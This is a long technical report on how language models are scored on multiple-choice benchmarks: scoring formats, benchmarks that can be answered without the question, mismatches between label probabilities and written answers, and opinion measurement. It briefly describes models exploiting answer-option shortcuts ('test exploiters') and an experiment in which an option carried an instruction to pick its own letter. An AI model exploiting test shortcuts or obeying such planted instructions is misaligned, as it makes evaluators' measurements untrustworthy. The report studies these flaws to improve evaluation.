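Developers often decide what data to train a large model on by training small models on each candidate dataset and comparing their benchmark scores. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (October 2026) asked which way of scoring makes that comparison reliable. They used 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, all with the same architecture and training procedure. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Models of the same language differed only in where the text came from, such as different web collections or machine translations from English. The researchers scored 11 snapshots of every model, taken between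 2 and 100 billion tokens into training, on 80 tasks in the four languages.

Two reasonable setups ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones, was −0.6. With six models and no ties, that means the setups disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs. A model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 was first in one ranking and last in the other, and two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top. A developer would have chosen different training data depending on the setup.

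The first setup scored answer texts and reported accuracy, while the other scored letters and reported the probability of the right answer. They also differed in length correction and in how they rescaled and averaged scores across tasks. The reversal therefore reflects the combined effect of all these choices and can't be attributed to the format alone.

Nobody knows which ranking was right, so Qian and colleagues judged setups by three properties that a useful signal should have:

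- Monotonicity. Scores should rise as a model sees more training text. The measure is the rank correlation between the number of tokens and the score.
- Non-randomness. The best model should end up far above guessing. The measure divides this distance by the typical fluctuation of the scores over the last five snapshots.
- Ranking consistency. The order of the models should stay much the same from one snapshot to the next. The measure is the average Kendall's tau between neighboring snapshots, leaving out the early part of training, when rankings are unstable.

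They tried all available combinations of eight choices, which gave 1,488 setups for the classification tasks. To compare two options for one choice, such as letters and texts, they took pairs of setups that were otherwise identical and counted how often each option did better on each property. They then repeated the analysis on snapshots of three larger models, OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B. The table shows the average share of comparisons that each option won, in percent:

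| Choice | Option | 2B models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Answer texts | 76 | 61 |
| Format | Letters | 20 | 38 |
| Measure | Probability of the right answer | 93 | 63 |
| Measure | Accuracy | 6 | 37 |

Letters did worst on the small models, which fits the finding that models learn symbol binding late. With letters, small models' scores hardly rose during training. Letters won only 2% of the comparisons on monotonicity for the small models and 30% for the larger ones. On ranking consistency, their share of wins rose from 33% to 71%. For Norwegian, the hybrid format did best on the larger models. The evidence on formats is narrower than the study as a whole, because only the Finnish and Norwegian tasks exist in more than one format, and the hybrid format exists only in Norwegian.

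Raw probability has a large advantage over accuracy on the small models because accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the best wrong one. If the right answer's probability doubles but it stays in second place, accuracy stays the same. Once a model answers many questions correctly, more answers change places during training and accuracy becomes a better signal.

However, the probability of the right answer ignores the wrong options, a weakness that the three properties can't reveal. A model that gets better at producing exam-like phrases may give every option more probability, and its score will then rise smoothly even if it can't tell the options apart any better. The right answer's share of the probability within the label set would avoid this, but the team could test it only on the Norwegian tasks, where it fell between raw probability and accuracy on the small models.

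Prompts with five solved examples beat prompts with none in 70% of the comparisons on small models, and using several prompt wordings worked better than using one. Dividing an answer's log-likelihood by its number of characters helped a little. The prior correction did well on non-randomness and badly on monotonicity. Picking the best option for each design choice separately gave a setup that ranked sixth out of the 264 that all four languages share, so developers probably don't need to search through every combination.

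Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an informative setup need not be valid. A setup could do well on all three properties while measuring a narrow skill or missing differences in the data that matter later. The measures can also rise for mechanical reasons. For example, taking the best score over several prompts instead of the average increases the distance from guessing even when the extra prompts add no information. They call the differences between small and large models suggestive because they had only three larger models, trained on different amounts of text.

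The study therefore doesn't show whether the web collection or the translated text made the better Norwegian model. A developer could find out by training larger models on both and testing them on tasks people use them for, but the small models were meant to avoid that expense.

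## Benchmarks that can be answered without the question

An evaluator can correct for label length, common wordings and a model's bias toward certain answer letters and still learn little about the model, because the benchmark may not measure the ability it is named for. A test has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it measures the ability people use it to measure. A reading test lacks construct validity if students can pass without reading the text.

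Researchers check a multiple-choice benchmark for this fault by replacing each question with an empty prompt or unrelated filler, scoring the same options, and counting how often the right option still scores highest. With four options, a model that needs the question should have an accuracy of about 25%. A much higher accuracy means that something in the options reveals the right one.

### HellaSwag without its passages

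Each HellaSwag question gives four possible endings to a passage from a how-to article or a video description, and the correct ending is the passage's real continuation. The original GPT model generated the wrong endings, and the benchmark's creators kept those that language models of the time scored as plausible but people found absurd.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in all 10,042 questions of HellaSwag's validation set, the part that evaluators normally use. The model found at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 85.1% of the questions, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". This figure is uncertain, because two people who also checked 100 of the questions agreed on whether they had such endings only 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected from coin flips.

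Gemini found language errors in 24.1% of the right endings and in 68.6% of the sets of three wrong endings. Much of this gap comes from comparing one ending with three. If wrong endings had errors as often as right ones, 56% of the sets would still contain an error.

The runs without the passage don't depend on anyone's taste. Chizhov and colleagues scored the endings by mean log-probability per token for ten models. For the two largest, they also listed the endings in the prompt and had the model write the number of its choice. These are some of the results in percent, with the accuracies without the passage added up from the rounded figures they published:

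| Model | Method | Accuracy with passage | Accuracy without | Same prediction both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Likelihood | 45 | 37 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Likelihood | 62 | 47 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Likelihood | 84 | 62 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Generation | 92 | 70 | 70 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Likelihood | 87 | 65 | 74 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Generation | 86 | 50 | 50 |

Averaged over all the runs, 68% of the predictions stayed the same without the passage. This doesn't show that the models ignore the passage, because even a model that understood every passage perfectly would keep its prediction on each question it could answer from the endings alone. With likelihood scoring, both 32-billion-parameter models gained 22 points of accuracy from the passage. Chizhov and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that for most questions the passage contains nothing more that the model uses.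 The stronger evidence against the benchmark is that these two models scored 62% and 65% without the passage, where random guessing gets 25%.

Memorizing answers from the training data could explain the models' correct choices, but not why Llama 3.2 1B chose the same wrong ending both times on 26% of the questions. The models' preferences also overlap a great deal. Without the passage, all ten got the same 18% of the questions right, and on a quarter of the questions none of them did. If their guesses had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than 1% of the questions.

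The two methods rank the 32B models differently, with OLMo ahead by likelihood and Qwen ahead by generation. When the endings were listed, Qwen gained 8 points both with and without the passage, but OLMo lost 15 points without it. Two models whose scores moved in opposite directions are too few to tell which method is easier to game.

### How much of a score comes from the options

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measure how much the options contribute to predictions that a model makes with the question in view. They split each option's score into two parts. With $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the list of options (if the prompt has one) and $x$ for the option to score:

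$$\log P(x \mid Q, C) = \underbrace{\log P(x \mid C)}_{\text{due to the options}} + \underbrace{\log P(x \mid Q, C) - \log P(x \mid C)}_{\text{due to the question}}$$

To get $P(x \mid C)$, they replace the question with an empty string. They call a prediction choice-sensitive if the part due to the options contributes more than the other part to the highest-scoring option's lead over the second-highest.

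In the two-text example, "Sports" scored 0.39 higher than "Business and Finance" on the interest-rate story when scores were summed. With the filler priors from the last example on contextual calibration (0.04 for "Sports" and 0.0027 for "Business and Finance"), the options add 2.70 to that lead and the story subtracts 2.30, so "Sports" won only because of its higher prior.

Cho and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. In the letter and hybrid formats, 20% to 40% of predictions were choice-sensitive, compared with 50% to 60% in the answer-text format. The share was generally lower for larger models and for instruction-tuned ones. Dividing scores by length didn't reduce the share.

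The estimate of 20% to 60% includes predictions that the question also supports, so it is not the share of predictions made without regard to the question. For example, if the options give the winner a lead of 2 and the question adds another 1.5, the prediction counts as choice-sensitive. Even if the options and the question had equally strong and unrelated effects, half of all predictions would count.

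Their breakdown for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU is more useful, because it also gives the share of right answers. These are percentages under the summed score:

| Format | Choice-sensitive predictions | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer texts | 52 | 32 | 59 |
| Letters | 24 | 60 | 70 |
| Hybrid | 24 | 54 | 64 |

In the answer-text format, the choice-sensitive predictions are barely more accurate than guesses. The model assigns some strings higher likelihood than others, largely regardless of which is correct. When the prompt lists the options, most of these predictions are right.

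### Adding a greeting to the options

Cho and colleagues then replaced one wrong option in each question with irrelevant text. With the summed score, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose "Hello, everyone." on 93% of HellaSwag questions, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. With the length-normalized score, it chose a three-sentence greeting on 41% of ARC-Challenge questions.

Their remedy is the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ):

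$$\text{NPSQ}(x) = \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C) - \log P(x \mid C)}{-\log P(x \mid C)} = 1 - \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C)}{\log P(x \mid C)}$$

The score is 0 if the question leaves the option's probability unchanged and 1 if the question makes the option certain. Both logarithms are sums over the same tokens, so dividing each by the number of tokens would not change the score. In the two-text example, NPSQ classifies both texts correctly. For the interest-rate story, "Sports" scores −0.22 and "Business and Finance" scores 0.27. For the football story, "Sports" scores 0.28 and "Business and Finance" scores 0.

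With NPSQ, fewer than 0.2% of predictions went to either greeting. This follows almost directly from the formula, since a question about science doesn't make a greeting more probable. In the letter format, an option that contained an instruction to choose its own letter still received 10% of MMLU predictions, down from 27% with the ordinary score.

The numerator is a prior correction, and in the answer-text format it is the prior-corrected score of Holtzman and colleagues with an empty question as the context. NPSQ therefore also discards how plausible an option is by itself, which is why the prior correction did badly on HellaSwag. But the denominator improves on the plain correction in one case, where the options for a thirsty person's drink were "water" and "coconut milk". The prior-corrected score picked "coconut milk", while NPSQ gives "water" 0.80 and "coconut milk" 0.50.

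NPSQ can pick the wrong answer when the model can already tell the right one from the list of options. Suppose the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.90 both with and without the question, and the question raises a wrong letter's probability from 0.02 to 0.03. The right letter gets an NPSQ of 0 and the wrong one 0.10, so NPSQ picks the wrong letter, even though its probability is only 0.03.

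Cho and colleagues found that NPSQ gave higher accuracy than the usual scores in the answer-text format and slightly lower accuracy in the other two. It also changed the ranking of the models, and they infer that some models previously thought strong may not really understand the questions. The example suggests a more ordinary explanation. NPSQ ranks options by how much the question raises their probability, and the question can't raise the right answer's probability much if the model had already found that answer without it.

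In these experiments, the solved examples stay in the prompt and the last question is blank. Few texts in a model's training data look like this, so $P(x \mid C)$ partly reflects how the model handles a malformed prompt. The choice of filler also matters, as it does in contextual calibration. In the runs by Chizhov and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B got 64.6% on HellaSwag with the passage removed and 52.3% with the passage replaced by the Latin filler "Lorem ipsum".

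### A biased rule or a revealing dataset

The 93% shows that the summed score is biased toward short, common strings, as it would be on any benchmark. It is not evidence against HellaSwag, since Cho and colleagues added the greeting themselves. A dataset whose right answers are recognizable without the question has a different fault, which would remain even if the scoring rule were unbiased. Either fault can leave predictions unchanged when the question is removed, so counting unchanged or choice-sensitive predictions can't distinguish them.

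Accuracy without the question can distinguish a biased scoring rule from a flawed dataset. If the rule is biased but the dataset is sound, the model keeps choosing the same strings and its accuracy is near chance. The choice-sensitive predictions on MMLU answer texts, which were right 32% of the time, come close to this. If the dataset is flawed, accuracy stays well above chance, as it does on HellaSwag.

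A biased scoring rule also affects results on HellaSwag. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of the questions right when the right ending was the longest and 59% otherwise. The gap is better explained by the scoring rule Chizhov and colleagues used, the mean per token, which favors long endings and so helps when the long one is right and hurts when it is wrong. They treat the gap as a fault of the benchmark, partly because the machine-written endings are often shorter. But by their own count, the right ending is the longest in only 23% of the questions and the shortest in another 23%, so always picking the longest would do no better than guessing.

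Evaluators can fix a biased scoring rule by changing it, but when a dataset's answer options give away the correct answer, someone has to rewrite those options or remove the questions. Until then, evaluators can at least report a model's accuracy without the question alongside its ordinary accuracy.

An item that a model can answer without the question isn't always flawed. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give an example in *BenchMarker* with the options "soda can", "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil" and "medicine". A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick, or because it works out that the question is probably about recycling, which more or less answers the question. *BenchMarker* counts an item as having a shortcut only if strong models solve it without the question and also fail to reconstruct the question.

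In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical exam questions, the best models reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions from the four answer options alone. Models that did better on the exams also reconstructed more questions, though some questions may simply be easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

### When the question is there

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. The same issue came up earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where classifiers that saw only the second sentence did much better than chance. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that such a classifier got right and edited the context it hadn't seen so that the correct label changed. Models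 trained on the full input mostly followed the edited context, even though the unedited sentence still strongly suggested the old label. A larger follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models sometimes rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

The reply applies even more strongly to results from trained classifiers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 87% of held-out questions right on HellaSwag and 39% on MMLU. On GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that an earlier team had selected to remove such faults, it got 93%. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10%, it got 41% after this training but only 23% when the researchers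 just prompted it with the options. The training taught it what right answers look like. These figures therefore show how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model, without this training, may use less of it.

Some models are better than others at answering from the options alone. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), every model trained to reason before answering beat every other model when only the options were visible. The best, Qwen3 32B, was 13 points above chance. Those models wrote out their reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about label scoring.

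### TruthfulQA's true and false answers

Truthfulness is one of the properties that safety researchers most want to measure, and many of them use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *TruthfulQA*, supplied each question with several true and several false reference answers. Two of the benchmark's scores, MC1 and MC2, rest on label likelihood:

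- MC1 uses one true answer and several false ones. The evaluator scores each as a continuation of the question, and the model is right if the true answer has the highest log-probability.
- MC2 uses several true answers. For each question, the evaluator adds up the true answers' shares of the probability within the label set, and the benchmark score is the average.

*LoFiT* (2024) and *No One Size Fits All* (2026) define MC2 this way, but *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of questions on which the true answers have more total probability than the false ones. If the true answers have a 0.55 share of the probability on every question, the model scores 55% by the first definition and 100% by the second. MC2 also depends on how many true and false answers each question has. By the first definition, a model that assigned every answer the same probability would score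 2/7 on a question with two true answers and five false ones.

Many of the false answers in TruthfulQA are paraphrases of each other. If the prompt lists all the options, a model can rule out the paraphrases, since only one option can be right. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) found that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% this way without seeing the question. This doesn't work on MC1 in its original form, because the model never sees the options together, but many evaluators now list them in the prompt.

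TruthfulQA's makers responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. Nearly all the models they tested on both versions did better with two options. They argue that extra options therefore don't seem to help models, so past scores are probably valid. This is weak evidence, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest gets 80% with two options and 68% with five, so it could gain several points from the trick on the old version and still do better on the new one.

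The new version has its own patterns. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answer text, such as the number of words, negations and hedges. Without the question, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing gets 50%. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

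Namjoo and colleagues point out that the pattern is partly legitimate, since the right response to a question built on a misconception is often "no". They removed the pairs that contributed most to it, leaving 476 of 790 pairs and bringing the classifier close to chance. Fourteen open models ranked nearly the same on the smaller set (rank correlation 0.915), so the pattern probably didn't determine which models looked more truthful.

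Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 83% on the two-option version, far more than the six features allow. Part of the difference may come from knowledge, since many TruthfulQA answers are complete claims, which a model can judge as true or false without the question. On such a benchmark, success without the question may reflect the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

A surface audit can also miss a dataset's main weakness. On PIQA, the same kind of classifier was almost at chance (50%), but Gemma 3 12B chose the right option 77% of the time without seeing the question and 86% with it. PIQA's wrong options look like its right ones and differ mainly in being bad ideas.

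### Guessing the answers to questions about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models to keep the models from learning it. They tested whether this worked with WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 four-option questions on harmless topics close to the knowledge needed for biological weapons. A model that guesses well gets a higher score on this test, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

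WMDP-Bio is easy to guess. Always picking the longest option gets 46%. Three larger models that saw only the options got 50% to 55%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three got right without the question and kept the other 868. These are accuracies in percent for their own models, where "strong" and "weak" describe how much text they filtered out of the training data:

| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
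|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

They read the high scores on the guessable questions as confirmation that the benchmark contains exploitable patterns. But if those questions needed only general test-taking tricks, a model without the biology should do about as well on them as one with it. Instead, filtering lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the guessable questions and by about 9 on the rest. One guessable question asks what an enzyme does in influenza, and only one option describes the enzyme correctly, so a model that knows virology can choose it without the question. The selection therefore seems to have removed many questions that do test biological knowledge, along with those that can be answered without it.

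Subtracting the 405 from each larger model's total leaves the three with 27% to 34% of the remaining 868 questions right from the options alone, so a score of 34% on those questions is weak evidence of any knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also scored the questions in the answer-text format, with length-corrected log-probabilities. They first dropped 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers. The filtered models scored at about chance. In this format, a model can't use shortcuts that depend on comparing the options, though a poor score may partly reflect its biases toward certain lengths and wordings. The same biases affect the unfiltered model on the same questions, so the gap between the two models' scores is better evidence of what filtering removed than either score alone.

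## Whether the top-scoring label is the answer the model gives

Even with a fair scoring rule and a sound benchmark, the top-scoring label may not be the answer a user would get. A chat model answers a multiple-choice question by writing a reply, and many current models write long reasoning first. The label with the highest probability, the answer in a direct reply and the conclusion after reasoning can all differ.

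Let $T_k$ be the set of all replies that settle on option $k$. The probability that the model answers $k$ is the total probability of those replies:

$$P(\text{answer } k \mid x) = \sum_{t \in T_k} P(t \mid x)$$

Letter scoring covers only replies that begin with the letter itself. In an invented example, a chat model answers the question about Earth's core, where B is "iron" and C is "magma", and begins 96% of its replies with "Sure". Its probability of starting with "C" is 0.0003 and with "B" 0.0001, so letter scoring picks magma. But after "Sure! The answer is", its probability of writing "B" is 0.90, so most users would read that the core is iron.

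Wiegreffe and colleagues' test for competing wordings compares the top label's lead with the probability outside the labels. It also works here if a reply that begins with a letter gives that letter as its answer. In the example, the lead is 0.0002 and about 0.9996 of the probability lies outside the labels, so the letter scores don't show which answer the model would give. The letter A needs extra care because a reply that starts with "A" may be starting a sentence rather than choosing that option.

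Instruction tuning makes the problem worse because it gives a model fixed habits for opening a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in which the researchers forced Gemma 4 31B to start with its most probable first token, then with less probable ones down to the twentieth. The instruction-tuned version gave the top token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, yet it solved nearly the same number of problems with each. The base version spread its probability more evenly, and its accuracy fell from 70% with the top token to 55% with the twentieth. So in the instruction-tuned model, the first token's probability mostly reflected style.

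### Disagreement in the chat models of 2023 and 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared letter scores with written answers for six instruction-tuned models, using a trained classifier to identify the option each reply chose. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to Gemma 7B. The table shows MMLU results in percent, for prompts with no solved examples and an instruction to give only a single letter. The figures for Llama 2 70B and Mixtral come from *My Answer is C*, and the rest come from *Look at the Text*.

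| Model | Letter score and written answer differ | Accuracy by letter score | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Two unrelated choices among four options would differ 75% of the time, so Gemma's top-scoring letter was close to unrelated to the answer it wrote. That letter was right only five percentage points more often than guessing, although the model wrote the right answer half the time. Comparing accuracy alone can miss such disagreement. Mixtral's accuracy differed by 0.4 points between the two methods, but they chose different options on 9% of the questions, and most of the resulting errors canceled out.

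Some of the mismatch arose because Llama 2 models began every reply with a space token and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". The researchers therefore also scored the option letters at the second token for Llama 2 and at the third for Gemma. This made the results only slightly more robust, probably because the answer letter isn't at the same position in every reply. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the written answers depended less on the order of the options than the letter scores did, even after the scores were corrected with PriDe.

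Refusals also caused mismatches between the top-scoring label and the written answer. Llama 2 7B refused all the questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero there. Letter scoring can't register a refusal unless the options include one, because it always picks the most probable letter.

These results come from old models, and the disagreement was already small for the larger ones. Letter scores may still be right for some chat models, but an evaluator has to check whether the top-scoring letter matches the answer the model gives.

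### Extracting the answer from a reply

Written answers have a problem too, because a person or program has to work out which option each reply chose. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested how well the usual methods do this. They ran eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, using four kinds of prompt. Four people then read 1,000 of the replies and recorded the answer in each, or that there was no valid one.

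The table gives the agreement between each method and the human readers as Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. "Patterns" are fixed rules that search the text for phrases such as "The answer is". xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers, and the table uses its 8-billion-parameter version.

| Method | Question and options only | Asked to reason first | Told the answer format | Solved examples |
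|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities after "Answer:" | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Letter scores agreed well with the written answers when the prompt fixed the format, but poorly when it didn't. Average accuracy barely reflects this disagreement. With only the question and options in the prompt, the eight models averaged 58.3% by letter scores and 59.7% when xFinder extracted their written answers. Scoring after "Answer:" gets past an opening like "Sure", but it also skips any explanation the model would have written before choosing.

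A fixed format makes answers easier to extract but can lower accuracy. On science and mathematics questions, accuracy measured with xFinder was 47.2% when the models reasoned first and 43.6% when they had to use the fixed format. On the humanities questions, reasoning made little difference.

Each extraction method has its own errors. The patterns found no answer in 5.5% of the unconstrained replies and 8.2% of those with reasoning, and the evaluation counted these as wrong. xFinder rarely misses an answer but often finds one where there is none. In one reply, the reasoning supported Europe as the source of most Venus figurines, but the final line was "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers marked such contradictory replies as invalid. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 contradictory replies, and xFinder recognized 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. It recognized 10.9% of another 1,000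 replies, which contained arguments for several options, as having no valid answer.

Molfese and colleagues also gave xFinder ambiguous replies that did not commit to any option. On MMLU-Redux, xFinder's smaller version still assigned an option to up to 96.9% of them. On two science benchmarks, the options that the larger version assigned were correct up to 89.9% of the time, so the extractor was apparently answering the questions itself. An evaluator who uses xFinder may credit a weak model with correct answers that the extractor supplied.

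These errors are a reason to use label scoring. But when the format is fixed, the patterns almost always extract the same answer as human readers. Extraction is therefore mainly a problem when models write freely, which label scoring doesn't measure.

### Models that reason before they answer

An evaluator can score labels with a reasoning model by inserting an empty reasoning passage and reading the probabilities after it, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) does to classify replies by their first token. Two studies from 2026 measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning.

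In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of it, each time cutting the reasoning off and closing the passage. On multiple-choice questions they recorded the option with the highest probability, so the answer given before any reasoning is a label-likelihood prediction. They tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B, the latter at two levels of reasoning effort.

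On multiple-choice questions, the forced answer stayed the same throughout the model's reasoning in 50% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. It did so in 8% to 31% of cases on math problems with numeric answers, and in 87% to 99% when the task was choosing which software tool to call. These figures are lower bounds on how often the answer before reasoning matches the final one, since an answer can change and change back. Datta and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning is redundant, but the differences between tasks matter more for label scoring. A label score taken before reasoning predicts the model's choice of tool fairly well and its answer to a math problem very poorly.

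Difficulty has a similar effect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to choose an answer letter at many points in their reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the letter probabilities predicted the final answer well from early on. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the predictions began near chance and improved only as the reasoning went on.

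One MMLU question asks what a short Python 3 program prints. Early in its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 favored the answer that would be right in Python 2. Dozens of steps later, it considered how the two versions differ and changed its answer. Scoring the labels before the reasoning would have picked the Python 2 answer.

Forcing an answer may also make a model look less decided than it is. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations. In smaller models, the probes' predictions improved as the reasoning went on but the forced answers didn't, possibly because the models had never learned to answer with their reasoning cut off.

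### Probabilities as opinions and beliefs

Researchers also use forced choices to measure what a model believes, values or tends to do. They ask a survey question, read the probabilities of the options and report them as the model's opinion. A mismatch between these probabilities and the model's written answer does more harm here than on an exam. Gemma's 30.2% on MMLU was low enough to suggest that something was wrong with the letter scores, but an opinion question has no correct answer, so no low score can reveal the problem.

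*My Answer is C* compares the top-scoring letter with the model's written answer on 414 public-issue questions from OpinionQA, a dataset based on Pew Research Center surveys. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases. Refusals caused much of this mismatch. Under some instructions, the model declined to answer about half the questions. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the mismatch fell to 13.3%.

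In the same experiment, the political views that Llama 2 70B appeared to hold depended on the prompt. When the prompt demonstrated the format with a dummy question ending in "Answer: C", the model gave "C" the highest probability on about 85% of the real questions, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Changing the dummy answer to "A/B/C" moved both the letter scores and the written answers toward A and B.

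*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) calculates the probability that a model assigns to a logical statement by dividing the likelihood of "YES" by the combined likelihood of "YES" and "NO". Replacing the labels with "True" and "False" moves these probabilities by about 0.1 but keeps the statements in the same order, so comparing statements is safer than relying on the exact values. In a test of whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, shifts of 0.1 in the same direction would change the sum by 0.2.

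*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's first-token scores for three options with how human annotators divided over the same options. It divides each raw logit by the sum of the three instead of applying softmax, so adding a constant to every logit changes the shares but not the model's probabilities. For example, logits of 10, 8 and 2 become shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, but adding 10 to each makes the shares 40%, 36% and 24%. This alone can make a model look closer to or further from human opinion.

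*Anosognosia in LLMs* uses summed scores because first-token probabilities often diverge from what models write. A summed score covers the whole label, but it still assumes that the reply starts with the label, an assumption that failed for the chat models above. It is probably harmless here because the researchers had trained the models on exactly the questions they scored this way. When they asked untrained models about their own state, they instead sampled three replies to each of 240 versions of the questions.

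Sampling is the better default for measuring a model's opinions and dispositions. The probabilities of the answer letters match the frequencies of written answers only if the model puts nearly all its probability on the letters, whereas repeated sampling also captures refusals and evasive replies. Sampling takes more compute and requires sorting the replies into options.

### Knowledge or behavior

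Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that written answers are an unreliable substitute for probabilities when testing what models have learned about English. One method is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The other is to ask the model which is the better English sentence. To answer, the model has to understand the request, compare the sentences and report the result, besides knowing the grammar.

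Hu and Levy tested three versions of Flan-T5, with up to 3 billion parameters, and three models from the GPT-3 family. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words, judge a single sentence and compare two sentences. Direct probabilities did as well as or better than answers to questions in nearly every comparison. The further a question was from word prediction, the less its answers correlated with the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar doesn't prove that it lacks the grammar. They compare string probabilities to a person's competence in a language, and the answers to performance, which can fall short of competence for unrelated reasons.

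Hu and Levy's argument is strong for small models and base models, and it applies outside grammar too. But their experiments don't compare probabilities with written answers. Even for the questions that asked for a judgment, they measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or of "1" and "2". In this report's terms, they compared something close to the answer-text format with something close to the letter format. Their result fits the finding that weak models score near chance with letters and better with answer texts.

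The result reverses for larger models, as it does on exams. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences. Direct probabilities were more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while questions were more accurate for models of that size or larger. Both methods did well, but they agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a kappa of about 25 on the scale used above.

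Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If so, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no evidence of this. They infer that the knowledge models use to judge sentences is real but distinct from the knowledge they use to produce them.

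Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a task on which direct probabilities score well below prompted answers. He tested whether models can identify which word to stress. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the sentence "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 such pairs, marked the stress with capitals, bold type and other common devices, and ran 17 models with up to 35 billion parameters. Direct probabilities beat chance for every model, but the three best results, including 95.3% for Gemma 4 31B, came from asking the model to choose A or B.

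Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom produce capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between them is hard to detect. In the forced choice, the sentences are part of the prompt and the model only has to produce a letter. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but it fell more with direct probabilities. The forced choice was significantly better in 12 cases, up from 5.

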